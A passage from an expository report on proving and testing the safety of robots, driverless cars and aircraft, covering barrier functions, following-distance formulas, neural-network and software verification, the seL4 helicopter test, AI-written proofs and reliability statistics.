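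*dh*/*dt* ≥ −*αh*

Here *α* is a positive constant. Far from the edge, *h* is large and can fall quickly. Close to the edge it can fall only slowly, and at the edge it cannot fall at all. The condition implies that *h* at time *t* is at least *h*(0)*e*^(−*αt*), where *h*(0) is its starting value. This lower bound never becomes negative if the machine starts inside the safe set, so the machine never leaves the set.

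For a robot near a wall, *h* can be the distance to the wall. The rate at which *h* falls is then the approach speed, which the condition limits to *α* times the distance. If *α* is 1 per second, a robot 0.5 metres away may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. At 0.25 metres the cap is 0.25 metres per second. A robot that started 0.5 metres away and always drove at the cap would be 18 centimetres from the wall after one second and 2.5 centimetres after three, but would never touch the wall.

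A filter enforces the condition by selecting the permitted command nearest to the one from the main controller. Suppose the controller commands the robot to move towards the wall at 0.8 metres per second and along it at 0.6. The filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 0.5 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. If the controller commands 0.3 metres per second towards the wall, the filter changes nothing.

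This simple version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If *α* is raised to 4 per second, the cap at 0.5 metres becomes 2 metres per second. A robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall at about 1.7 metres per second. The engineer therefore has to build the braking distance into the function, for example by setting *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*. With *α* back at 1 per second, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second may not accelerate once it is within 4 metres of the wall. If it were still going at that speed at 3 metres, the filter would make it brake at half its full capacity. A Simplex monitor would not intervene until the robot was just over 2 metres away, and would then brake as hard as possible.

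The engineer must also show that at least one permitted command always exists. A robot with a wall in front and a forklift coming up behind might have none. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for such cases. They also describe a stricter condition that must hold under every disturbance in a stated range. If wheel slip can add up to 0.1 metres per second to the robot's speed, the speed cap at a distance of 0.5 metres drops from 0.5 to 0.4 metres per second. The main difficulty is finding a suitable *h*. This takes one line of algebra for a wall, but for a complex machine it is as hard as finding the safe set for Simplex.

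### A following distance for driverless cars

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) starts from the fact that no car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because other drivers can cause one. A car boxed in on a busy motorway can do nothing if the drivers around it decide to hit it. The three researchers, who worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, set the narrower goal that the car should never cause an accident. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It covers hitting a car from behind, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility, and avoiding an accident when the car can do so without causing another.

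*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the model, describes each rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car can check the condition from current measurements, such as whether the gap ahead is long enough. When the condition fails, the car must carry out the response, such as braking. The rule has to guarantee that the car will stay safe if it starts the response in time.

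For following another car, the formula comes from imagining the worst case. The lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a response time *ρ* to react, and during that time it may even be accelerating, at up to *a*. It covers a distance of *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v*ᵣ + *aρ*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, and needs (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b* to stop. Meanwhile the lead car, braking at no more than *B*, travels *v*f²/2*B*. The gap has to make up the difference:

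*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/2*b* − *v*f²/2*B*

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. The table gives the required gap for two cars travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared, and a lead car that brakes at up to 8 metres per second squared.

| Part of the formula | Following car brakes at 4 m/s² | Following car brakes at 8 m/s² |
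|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Braking distance of the following car | 57.8 m | 28.9 m |
| Braking distance of the lead car, subtracted | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| **Minimum gap** | **43.2 m** | **14.3 m** |

The proof that the car will not run into the one ahead is again an induction. While the gap is longer than the minimum, there is no collision. When it shrinks to the minimum, the car responds, and the formula guarantees that it can stop in time. Either the gap grows again or the car stops, and in both cases the argument starts over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule and the one for cars that meet head-on in the same lane. In the head-on case both cars must brake, so at 20 metres per second with braking of 4 metres per second squared they need about 136 metres between them.

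As with the robot on the dusty floor, the proof is equally valid for 43 metres and for 14, but a gap of 14 metres is not enough if the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters are a choice. The car cannot measure how well the car ahead can brake, and a cautious designer might assume that every lead car can stop instantly, which would increase the gap in the first column to 68 metres. They argue that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what a driver may reasonably assume about other people. The size of the gap is therefore partly a political decision about how much risk to accept so that roads can carry more traffic.

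### Can a proof replace test miles?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye wanted a proof because demonstrating safety by driving alone was impractical. They put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving, and they suppose that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and a company would have to start again after every change to the planning software. It could also accumulate easy miles on empty roads. The researchers instead propose to prove that the driving decisions are safe and to test only the sensing statistically, on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

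The case against relying on miles alone is strong, but the proof removes only some of the reasons for driving them. It covers the car's decisions, assuming that the hardware works and the car perceives its surroundings correctly. It also guarantees only that the car won't be to blame for a crash, so it gives little indication of how many people will die in crashes that other drivers start. A regulator who wants to know the car's overall fatality rate still needs evidence about the complete system, including its hardware and perception.

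The figure of 100,000 hours also depends on the car detecting each object with at least two independent sensing systems. As with the paired channels in factory robots, most of the benefit would be lost if the systems shared even a small fraction of their mistakes. For example, low sun or heavy rain could affect the camera and the other sensor at once.

### Roads that do not match the formula

Two years later, Koopman, Osyk and Weast examined how the formula applies on real roads in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). They confirmed it for common situations but found that it could miss a collision that happens partway through braking. Intel, which then owned Mobileye, paid for the work and employed Weast, so the criticism did not come from a rival.

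The problem arises when the following car has better brakes than the lead car. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, the lead car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, and the following car brakes at 8. The original formula gives a negative number because the following car stops in a shorter distance, so it permits a gap of zero. But in the half-second before the following car reacts, it is still accelerating while the lead car slows down, and by the time their speeds match it has gained about 2.4 metres. If the gap is smaller than that, it hits the lead car. The original proof did not cover this case because it assumed that the following car brakes less hard than the lead car. Koopman and colleagues added a correction.

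Their more serious objection is that nobody knows the braking figures precisely. Friction depends on the tyres, the temperature and the strip of road under each wheel. A downhill slope reduces braking, and a car in a tight bend is already using part of its grip to turn. Brakes also work less well when they overheat or get wet. On a 10% downhill slope with a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at only about 2.9 metres per second squared. If the car ahead is on a cleared strip and can still brake at 8, the gap in the earlier example has to be 64 metres instead of 43.

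Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), and expressed braking as a share of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. The table gives their results for a lead car that can brake at 0.7 to 1 *g*.

| Braking of the following car | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 1 *g* or more | 16.7 m |
| 0.6 to 1 *g* | 40.5 m |
| 0.5 to 0.6 *g* | 52.4 m |
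| 0.4 to 0.5 *g* | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 to 0.4 *g* | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 to 0.3 *g* | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 *g* | 695.3 m |

The gap ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres across all the combinations they considered. Always allowing for the worst case would make a car useless on a dry summer road, but if it assumed average conditions, its proof of safety would not apply on ice. Even the largest gap can fail in an icy valley they describe, where the lead car slides down one side and partway up the other, then slides back into the car behind.

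Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, such as flat dry motorway or a hill that may be icy, and proving a separate envelope for each. The car would switch between envelopes as conditions change, and could switch early, for instance before a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof holds inside each part, but the car may not correctly recognise which part it is in, and engineers have to estimate that uncertainty statistically. This seems the right place for the uncertainty, because engineers can test how often a car mistakes ice for wet tarmac. Koopman and colleagues left the method for managing the switches to future work.

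### When the car misjudges what is around it

The formula also needs the lead car's distance and speed. If the car overestimates the lead car's speed by 10%, the calculated gap shrinks from 43 metres to 38. If it doesn't detect the lead car, it never calculates a gap.

One answer is to give the safety monitor its own, simpler way of detecting obstacles. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a laser scanner and a conventional geometric algorithm do this separately from the neural network. Engineers can prove that the algorithm will detect any obstacle whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *x* is its distance and *k* and *b* depend on the scanner. This limits the car's speed, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.1 metres. The algorithm is then guaranteed to detect an obstacle half a metre high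 only within 40 metres. A car that takes half a second to react and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from a speed of at most 16 metres per second.

The algorithm does not know where the lanes are, so the car may make an emergency stop for something harmless beside the road. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety monitor use the neural network's estimate of the lane markings. Safety standards normally forbid this, because an error in the network could then disable the monitor. Bansal and colleagues prove that it does no harm if the borrowed function is independent of the one the monitor checks. The monitor can therefore use lane detection, which can be wrong without making obstacle detection wrong. It must not use anything that feeds into the network's obstacle detection, because one fault could then cause errors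 in both the network and the monitor.

They tested the design in a driving simulator by making the network ignore an obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs with the network alone, and both safety designs stopped it every time. When the obstacle was in the next lane, there were no crashes, but Perception Simplex finished only one of ten runs because it kept making emergency stops. The new design eased off the accelerator instead and finished seven. In a separate simulator, Bansal and colleagues also had the monitor send the obstacle's location to the planning software so that the car could steer around it. The car then completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its own lane.

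The proof assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles do not move towards the car, which excludes crossing pedestrians and oncoming traffic. Lane detection also may not be independent of obstacle detection, because in the test car one neural network did both using the same cameras and laser scanner. A fault in the shared part could corrupt both, and the monitor might then place a real obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake, whereas Perception Simplex would have stopped. Bansal and colleagues accept that the new design gives less protection when both functions fail. They treat such failures as outside the guarantee, but these may not be rare when a single network performs both functions from shared inputs.

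Engineers can also measure perception errors and allow for them, using a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose they record the error in a car's distance estimate on 999 occasions and sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next occasion is of the same kind, its error has at least a 99% chance of being no larger than the 990th on the list, so engineers can add that amount to the following distance. They can use recorded recovery times in the same way to set a deadline by which a backup will probably have brought the machine back. But 99% is low for a car that measures distances many times a second, and recordings from clear days give no guarantee in fog.

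### The cost of too much caution

Every allowance for bad brakes, slopes or sensor error makes the envelope smaller. At 20 metres per second, a gap of 43 metres takes a little over two seconds to cover, close to the two-second rule many drivers learn. A gap of 64 metres takes more than three seconds, and in heavy traffic other drivers will move into it. Each time, the gap becomes too short and the car has to brake, which may surprise the driver behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that an overly defensive car would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

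People may also switch off a system that interferes too often. The US Air Force's F-16s carry an automatic system that rolls the aircraft level and pulls it up if it is about to hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected a single false pull-up would be enough for pilots to turn it off, leaving them with no protection. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started the recovery themselves when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remained to save the aircraft. They ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions".

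## Formal verification of software and neural networks

A proof about a safety envelope assumes that the monitor's software computes the formula correctly. Suppose a programmer works in millimetres and stores the square of a robot's speed in a 16-bit variable, which holds whole numbers up to 65,535 and then wraps around to zero. At 0.25 metres per second the monitor works, because 250 squared is 62,500, which fits. At 2 metres per second the square is 4,000,000, and the variable holds 2,304. With braking of 1 metre per second squared, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of about 1 millimetre instead of 2 metres.

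Formal verification can rule out this kind of mistake. An engineer states a property, for example that the calculated stopping distance is never shorter than the true one, and proves that the program has it for every input in a stated range. Testing can't do this except for very small programs. If a function reads eight bytes, a computer testing a million inputs a second takes about 585,000 years to try them all. A proof covers all of them, but only for the property the engineer stated, and only if the engineer described the hardware and surroundings accurately.

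### Covering every case

Model checking is the most direct method. The tool starts from the program's initial state, follows every possible next step, and continues until it finds no new states. If it reaches a forbidden state, it prints the path that led there so the engineer can replay the failure. A model checker that went through the robot's speeds one millimetre per second at a time would report an error at 256 mm/s, because the variable stores the square of 256 as zero.

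Formal verification is difficult because software can have so many possible states. Control logic with 20 on/off variables has about a million, and with 40 it has about a trillion. Tools reduce the work by describing many states with one formula, or by following the program for only a fixed number of steps. Bounded model checking, as the second method is called, can miss an error that takes longer to appear.

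Theorem proving uses a written proof instead of a search. A person or a program writes the steps, and a separate proof checker confirms each one. A proof by induction can cover a loop that runs any number of times, but it takes much more skilled work to write. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a project that used both methods on the core library of the Rust programming language. Bounded model checking suited the straightforward code, while data structures full of pointers needed unbounded proofs. In the first year, contributors wrote 725 test programs for the model checker by hand, and just over 50 unbounded proofs.

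For machines that move, engineers use reachability analysis, which tracks a set of possible positions and speeds at once. Suppose a robot's measured position may be wrong by 5 centimetres either way, its speed is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres per second, and its brakes deliver between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second squared. After one second of braking, it must be between 1.30 and 1.70 metres beyond the measured starting point. It stops within 2.5 metres of that point, so it can't hit an obstacle 2.6 metres away unless one of the real values lies outside its range.

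### A neural network small enough to check by hand

Most networks that engineers try to verify are long formulas without loops. Each artificial neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by fixed weights, and passes the result through a simple function. The commonest is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with two such neurons might compute:

*y* = ReLU(*x* − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − *x*), for *x* between 0 and 1

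Suppose the engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 0.5. A crude tool works out a range for each neuron and adds up the largest values. Each neuron can reach 0.5, so the tool proves only that *y* is at most 1, which is too weak. The first neuron reaches 0.5 at *x* = 1 and the second at *x* = 0, but the tool doesn't account for both depending on the same *x*. It can prove the 0.5 limit by splitting the range of *x* in the middle.

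| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x* − 0.5) | ReLU(0.5 − *x*) | Upper bound on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two halves together cover every input, so the property is proved. Engineers call this procedure branch and bound. The tool discards any part where the bound proves the property and splits the others again, while also searching for inputs that break the property. If the engineer had asked the tool to prove *y* ≤ 0.4, it would have found that *x* = 0 gives 0.5 and stopped with that counterexample.

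Better bounds reduce the number of splits needed. Between 0 and 1, the first neuron's output never rises above the straight line 0.5*x*, and the second never rises above 0.5(1 − *x*). The two lines add up to 0.5 whatever *x* is, which proves the property without any splitting. In a larger network, though, the gaps between the lines and the true outputs build up from layer to layer. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the best tools in this annual contest combine straight-line bounds with branch and bound.

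The number of cases to check doubles with every neuron that might be either on or off, so two neurons give four cases and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on the method. Good bounds settle many neurons at once, so a tool normally checks only a tiny fraction of the cases, but nobody can guarantee that it will finish in a reasonable time. A tool can instead split the range of each input, which works well when there are few inputs. Halving the ranges of five inputs gives 32 parts, but doing the same for the 150,528 colour values in a typical test photograph would give a number of parts with more than 45,000 digits.

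### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration, that tell pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers computed the advice by optimisation and stored it in large tables, rather than writing a rule for each entry. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) checked the advice against a hybrid-systems model, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a new instruction to climb.

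In a simplified example of the kind of condition involved, two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same height, and one pilot receives an instruction to climb. The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and pulls up at a quarter of *g*, about 8 feet per second squared, until the aircraft is climbing at 25 feet per second. If the instruction comes 15 seconds before the aircraft meet, the aircraft climbs about 210 feet. If it comes 8 seconds before, the aircraft climbs only 36 feet, which is too little to meet a required vertical gap of 100 feet.

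Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to establish the positions and speeds from which advice is safe, given assumptions about how pilots respond. They then compared the result with the real system and found that the version they examined sometimes gave advice that conflicted with the theorem. Each conflict gives the designers a specific entry to check, which an average collision rate from simulation does not. The entry is not always wrong, because in some situations no advice would be safe.

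The best-known early proofs about neural networks concern the ones that replaced the table in ACAS Xu, the version for pilotless aircraft. Each of the 45 networks has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and motion of two aircraft. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Once a tool has fixed every neuron as on or off, the network is linear and standard methods can check it. Reluplex fixed a neuron only when necessary, which let it handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

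According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 contest, each of the 186 checks had a limit of 116 seconds, and three tools completed them all. They proved that the property held in 139 checks and was false in 47, about a quarter. A false property is not necessarily dangerous. For example, one of the ten properties forbids a network from ranking "no alert needed" last when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and a network that breaks this rule may give a needless warning.

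Each of the 139 proofs covers a single piece of advice given at a single moment, so even together they do not show that two aircraft will stay apart. To prove something about a flight, a tool has to work out the range of advice the network could give, calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later, feed those positions back into the network and repeat. The uncertainty usually grows with each round. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, can do this for a network that controls a car's following distance. The ten properties also involve only two aircraft, and similar networks failed to keep three apart in Mehmood and colleagues' F-16 simulation.

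### What network verifiers handle in 2026

The winner of the 2026 contest, the tool α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The table gives its results on some of the tasks closest to robots and vehicles, with ordinary image classifiers for comparison.

| Task | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier (VGG16) | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
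| Indoor objects seen by a slightly moved camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool proved all 18 properties for VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, although some of those properties allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, but over a third of the checks on them remained unsettled because their arithmetic is more complicated. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which save computing power by rounding their internal values to plus or minus one.

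Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for image classifiers trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. If each colour value may change by up to 2/255 of its range, the better-certified classifier is right about 84% of the time, and a verifier can guarantee its answer for 66% of the images. At 8/255, these figures fall to 57% and 35%. Classifiers trained only for accuracy get well over 95% of these photographs right. In a perception system, such a loss of accuracy could easily cause more accidents than the proof prevents.

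Network verification looks more useful for the envelope itself. A barrier function is hard to find by hand for a complex machine, but a network can learn one, and a verifier can check that it works in every state. The contest included 12 such learned functions for machines with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving that six worked and finding counterexamples to the other six, which an engineer might otherwise have trusted.

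The verifiers also have bugs. Organisers recorded wrong answers or faulty counterexamples from eight of the 13 tools, including 94 from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. However, a lack of recorded errors doesn't prove that a tool is correct. On the vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported 200 proofs, compared with 123 from the winner, but the task's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so false proofs would probably have gone unnoticed. The organisers want tools to eventually supply proofs that separate software can check.

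Rounding causes a subtler problem, because most verifiers' proofs assume exact numbers while a computer rounds at every step. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise controller, the contest's winning tool proved 34 and refuted 16, but two other tools refuted 17, so at least one property was reported as both proved and refuted. No tool lost points, probably because the contest does not penalise a counterexample that works only within a small numerical tolerance. An engineer working on a real car would want the proved limit to leave a margin larger than the rounding error.

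### Why perception resists proof

To state a property, an engineer has to define a set of inputs exactly and specify the required output. This is easy for ACAS Xu, because "another aircraft dead ahead and closing" can be written as a range for each of the network's five inputs. Nobody has a similar definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which is why engineers train networks to find pedestrians instead of writing a rule. The definition would have to include a child half hidden by a bin and exclude a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus.

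Researchers therefore prove a narrower claim, that the network's answer for a photograph that a person has labelled stays the same when the pixels change slightly. In the vision-transformer checks, each colour value could change by 1/255 of its range. A pedestrian taking one step changes many pixels by far more. The checks with a moving camera are closer to a robot's operating conditions, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Each proof covers only slight variations of one photograph, so thousands of proofs still leave out nearly everything the camera might record.

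A second network can help by generating the scenes. One of the contest's tasks uses a network that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and generates an image of a vehicle that far ahead. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. α,β-CROWN proved eight of the task's 21 properties and refuted 12. The proofs apply only to images the generating network can produce, so an engineer still needs real photographs to check whether those images cover real road conditions.

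Perception Simplex avoids the problem because its proof is about an obstacle's height and distance, which have exact definitions. The drawback is that its laser-scanner algorithm can't distinguish a pedestrian from a post. If a vehicle must distinguish them, its developers have to measure how often it gets this wrong.

### A verified kernel in a helicopter

Conventional software is easier to specify. The best-known test of a verified system in an autonomous vehicle concerned computer security. In 2013 the US defence research agency DARPA hired professional attackers to break into the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by developers of the seL4 kernel, the attackers gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere they liked. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme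 then set out to rebuild the software around a few verified parts, trying the tools first on a small quadcopter.

A kernel is the core of an operating system, and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. seL4 is a kernel with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers proved that everything the code does matches a formal description, and that a program can never change data unless the access rules allow it. This guarantee is a safety constraint in software. For example, if an aircraft's camera program has no permission to send commands to the flight computer, it can't send them, even if an attacker fully controls the camera program.

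Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion. They first ran the helicopter's mission software unchanged inside one sealed compartment on top of seL4. This step added no protection by itself. They then divided the software into several compartments with narrow channels between them. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts in a programming language that prevents many common errors. They left the camera software in an ordinary Linux compartment that they expected to have weaknesses.

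In February 2017 the attackers tried again, this time during a flight with a safety pilot on board. They had all the code and documentation, and the team had given them full control of the camera compartment. A virus on a USB stick also attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

The test was severe because the attackers began inside the system, but it involved only one vehicle and one team of attackers. The proofs also covered only part of what kept the helicopter safe. seL4's developers note that their proofs do not cover information leaked through timing. The proof for the program that sets up the compartments applied to a model of that program, not to its actual code. The argument that the verified parts together made the helicopter secure was informal. No one proved that the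 helicopter flies well, and an isolated flight computer can still steer into a hillside if its map is wrong.

### Where bugs remain in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for errors in software that already had machine-checked proofs. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, systems in which several computers have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs by reading code and running tests, some of which caused servers to crash or return incorrect results.

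The location of the bugs matters more than their number. Faria (2017), in a message to a system safety mailing list titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the researchers as explaining that all the bugs lay where verified code met the specification, the thin layer of unverified code that connects the program to the operating system, or the tools the developers used. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for errors in the verified protocols and found none.

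Each kind of bug needs a different remedy. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may guarantee too little or too much. For example, if a specification doesn't require a server to carry out each request only once, a program proved to meet it may carry out a request twice. Engineers can find such gaps by testing the specification with examples. They can find wrong assumptions about the operating system by feeding the connecting layer damaged or repeated messages.

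The same pattern has appeared in newer software. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes running large numbers of generated inputs through a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The program and its proof were written in Lean, and the tests exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that executes Lean programs. The proof rested on the unverified assumption that the runtime was correct.

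Fonseca and colleagues point out that many of the known bugs in unverified distributed systems are in the protocols themselves. They found no such bugs in the verified systems after searching for eight months, so there is good evidence that a proof prevents bugs in the part it covers. An assessor testing a verified safety monitor should therefore spend most of the time on its sensor inputs, its connection to the brakes and the wording of its requirements.

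### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to take too much labour for most projects. Anthropic estimates that verifying seL4 took about 20 person-years, and most of the software in a robot changes too quickly for that much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that labour is largely no longer the obstacle for one kind of property. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods firm, and used its own AI model, Claude, to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

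OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes a project that began with fuzz tests, short programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Software automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then wrote the proofs. Each proof covers every input up to 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a fuzz test happened to try. The proofs apply to the compiled machine instructions, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed, and prepared fixes.

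Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, reports 180 million lines of proofs. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody will read these proofs, or needs to. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the checker rejects every invalid step and makes the AI try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine very carefully. An engineer can therefore rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, which is true of few other things an AI can produce.

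The engineer still has to trust the statement that the AI proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs for 239 entry points into the libraries, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a modelled version of Linux. The proved programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This does not guarantee correct output, so an image library that turned every picture upside down could still meet the proved statement.

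"Does not crash" is a convenient property to verify because it means the same thing for almost every program. For other properties, someone has to decide what the program is for. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but Fonseca and colleagues' results support them. A checker will accept a flawless proof of the wrong property, and this risk is greatest when the same AI writes the model, the property and the proof.

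Sometimes the property to be proved is already written down. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for that compression format. Few such documents exist for driverless cars. The nearest equivalent is a rule such as the following-distance formula, and an AI could probably now prove that a car's software implements it exactly. Engineers would still have to choose the formula's braking figures and decide what the car should do when camera data leaves it unclear whether there is a vehicle ahead.

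## How much failure-free operation a reliability claim needs

Nobody can prove how a driverless car will interpret every scene its camera records, so developers have to drive it and count its mistakes. A test fleet may drive for years without killing anyone and still have a death rate above zero. The longer it drives without a death, the lower the death rate its developer can claim.

### Three divided by the failure rate

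Suppose a car has the same small chance *p* of causing a death in every mile. It completes one mile without a death with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* miles with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the developer needs a test so long that a car with rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

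The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applies this formula to the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. It would need 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, and 422 million at 99%.

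The 95% means that a car with a higher death rate would probably have failed the test. It isn't the probability that this car is safe, which also depends on what the assessor knew about the car beforehand.

The test also fails many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car twice as safe has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a car ten times as safe has a 74% chance. After one death, the developer needs 435 million miles in total to make the same claim.

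The rule works for any unit of use. The warehouse fleet's two million hours without an injury support a claim that the injury rate is at most 1.5 per million hours. A thousand robots working 4,000 hours each per year could injure six people a year and still be within that limit.

### Software for aircraft

Aircraft designers have much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), from NASA's Langley Research Center, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. Even if engineers ran several copies at once, they would wait a long time for the first failure.

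| Copies running | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Even 114 years is too short for a sound claim, because one failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Under the 3/*p* rule, 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without failing. Butler and Finelli add that a laboratory can rarely afford to test more than ten copies because these systems are so expensive.

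Software that rarely receives input takes less time to test, because testers can supply inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach its first expected failure. A flight controller already receives about ten inputs a second, so this method saves no time. It does save time for protective functions that people rarely use. To show that an emergency stop fails at most once in a thousand demands, a tester has to press it about 3,000 times without a failure, which might take a week. The tester must also press it under realistic conditions, for instance with the vehicle moving and fully loaded.

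### Fixing bugs along the way

Developers fix bugs as they find them, so the final version of a program should be more reliable than its overall test record indicates. Reliability-growth models are meant to account for this improvement. An analyst plots the failure rate after each fix, fits a curve and extends it to predict the rate of the latest version.

Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to failure data for a program from an earlier experiment. The program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. On the curve, each fix divides that probability by about four. The target for a ten-hour flight at ten inputs per second is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which the curve reaches after 23 fixes.

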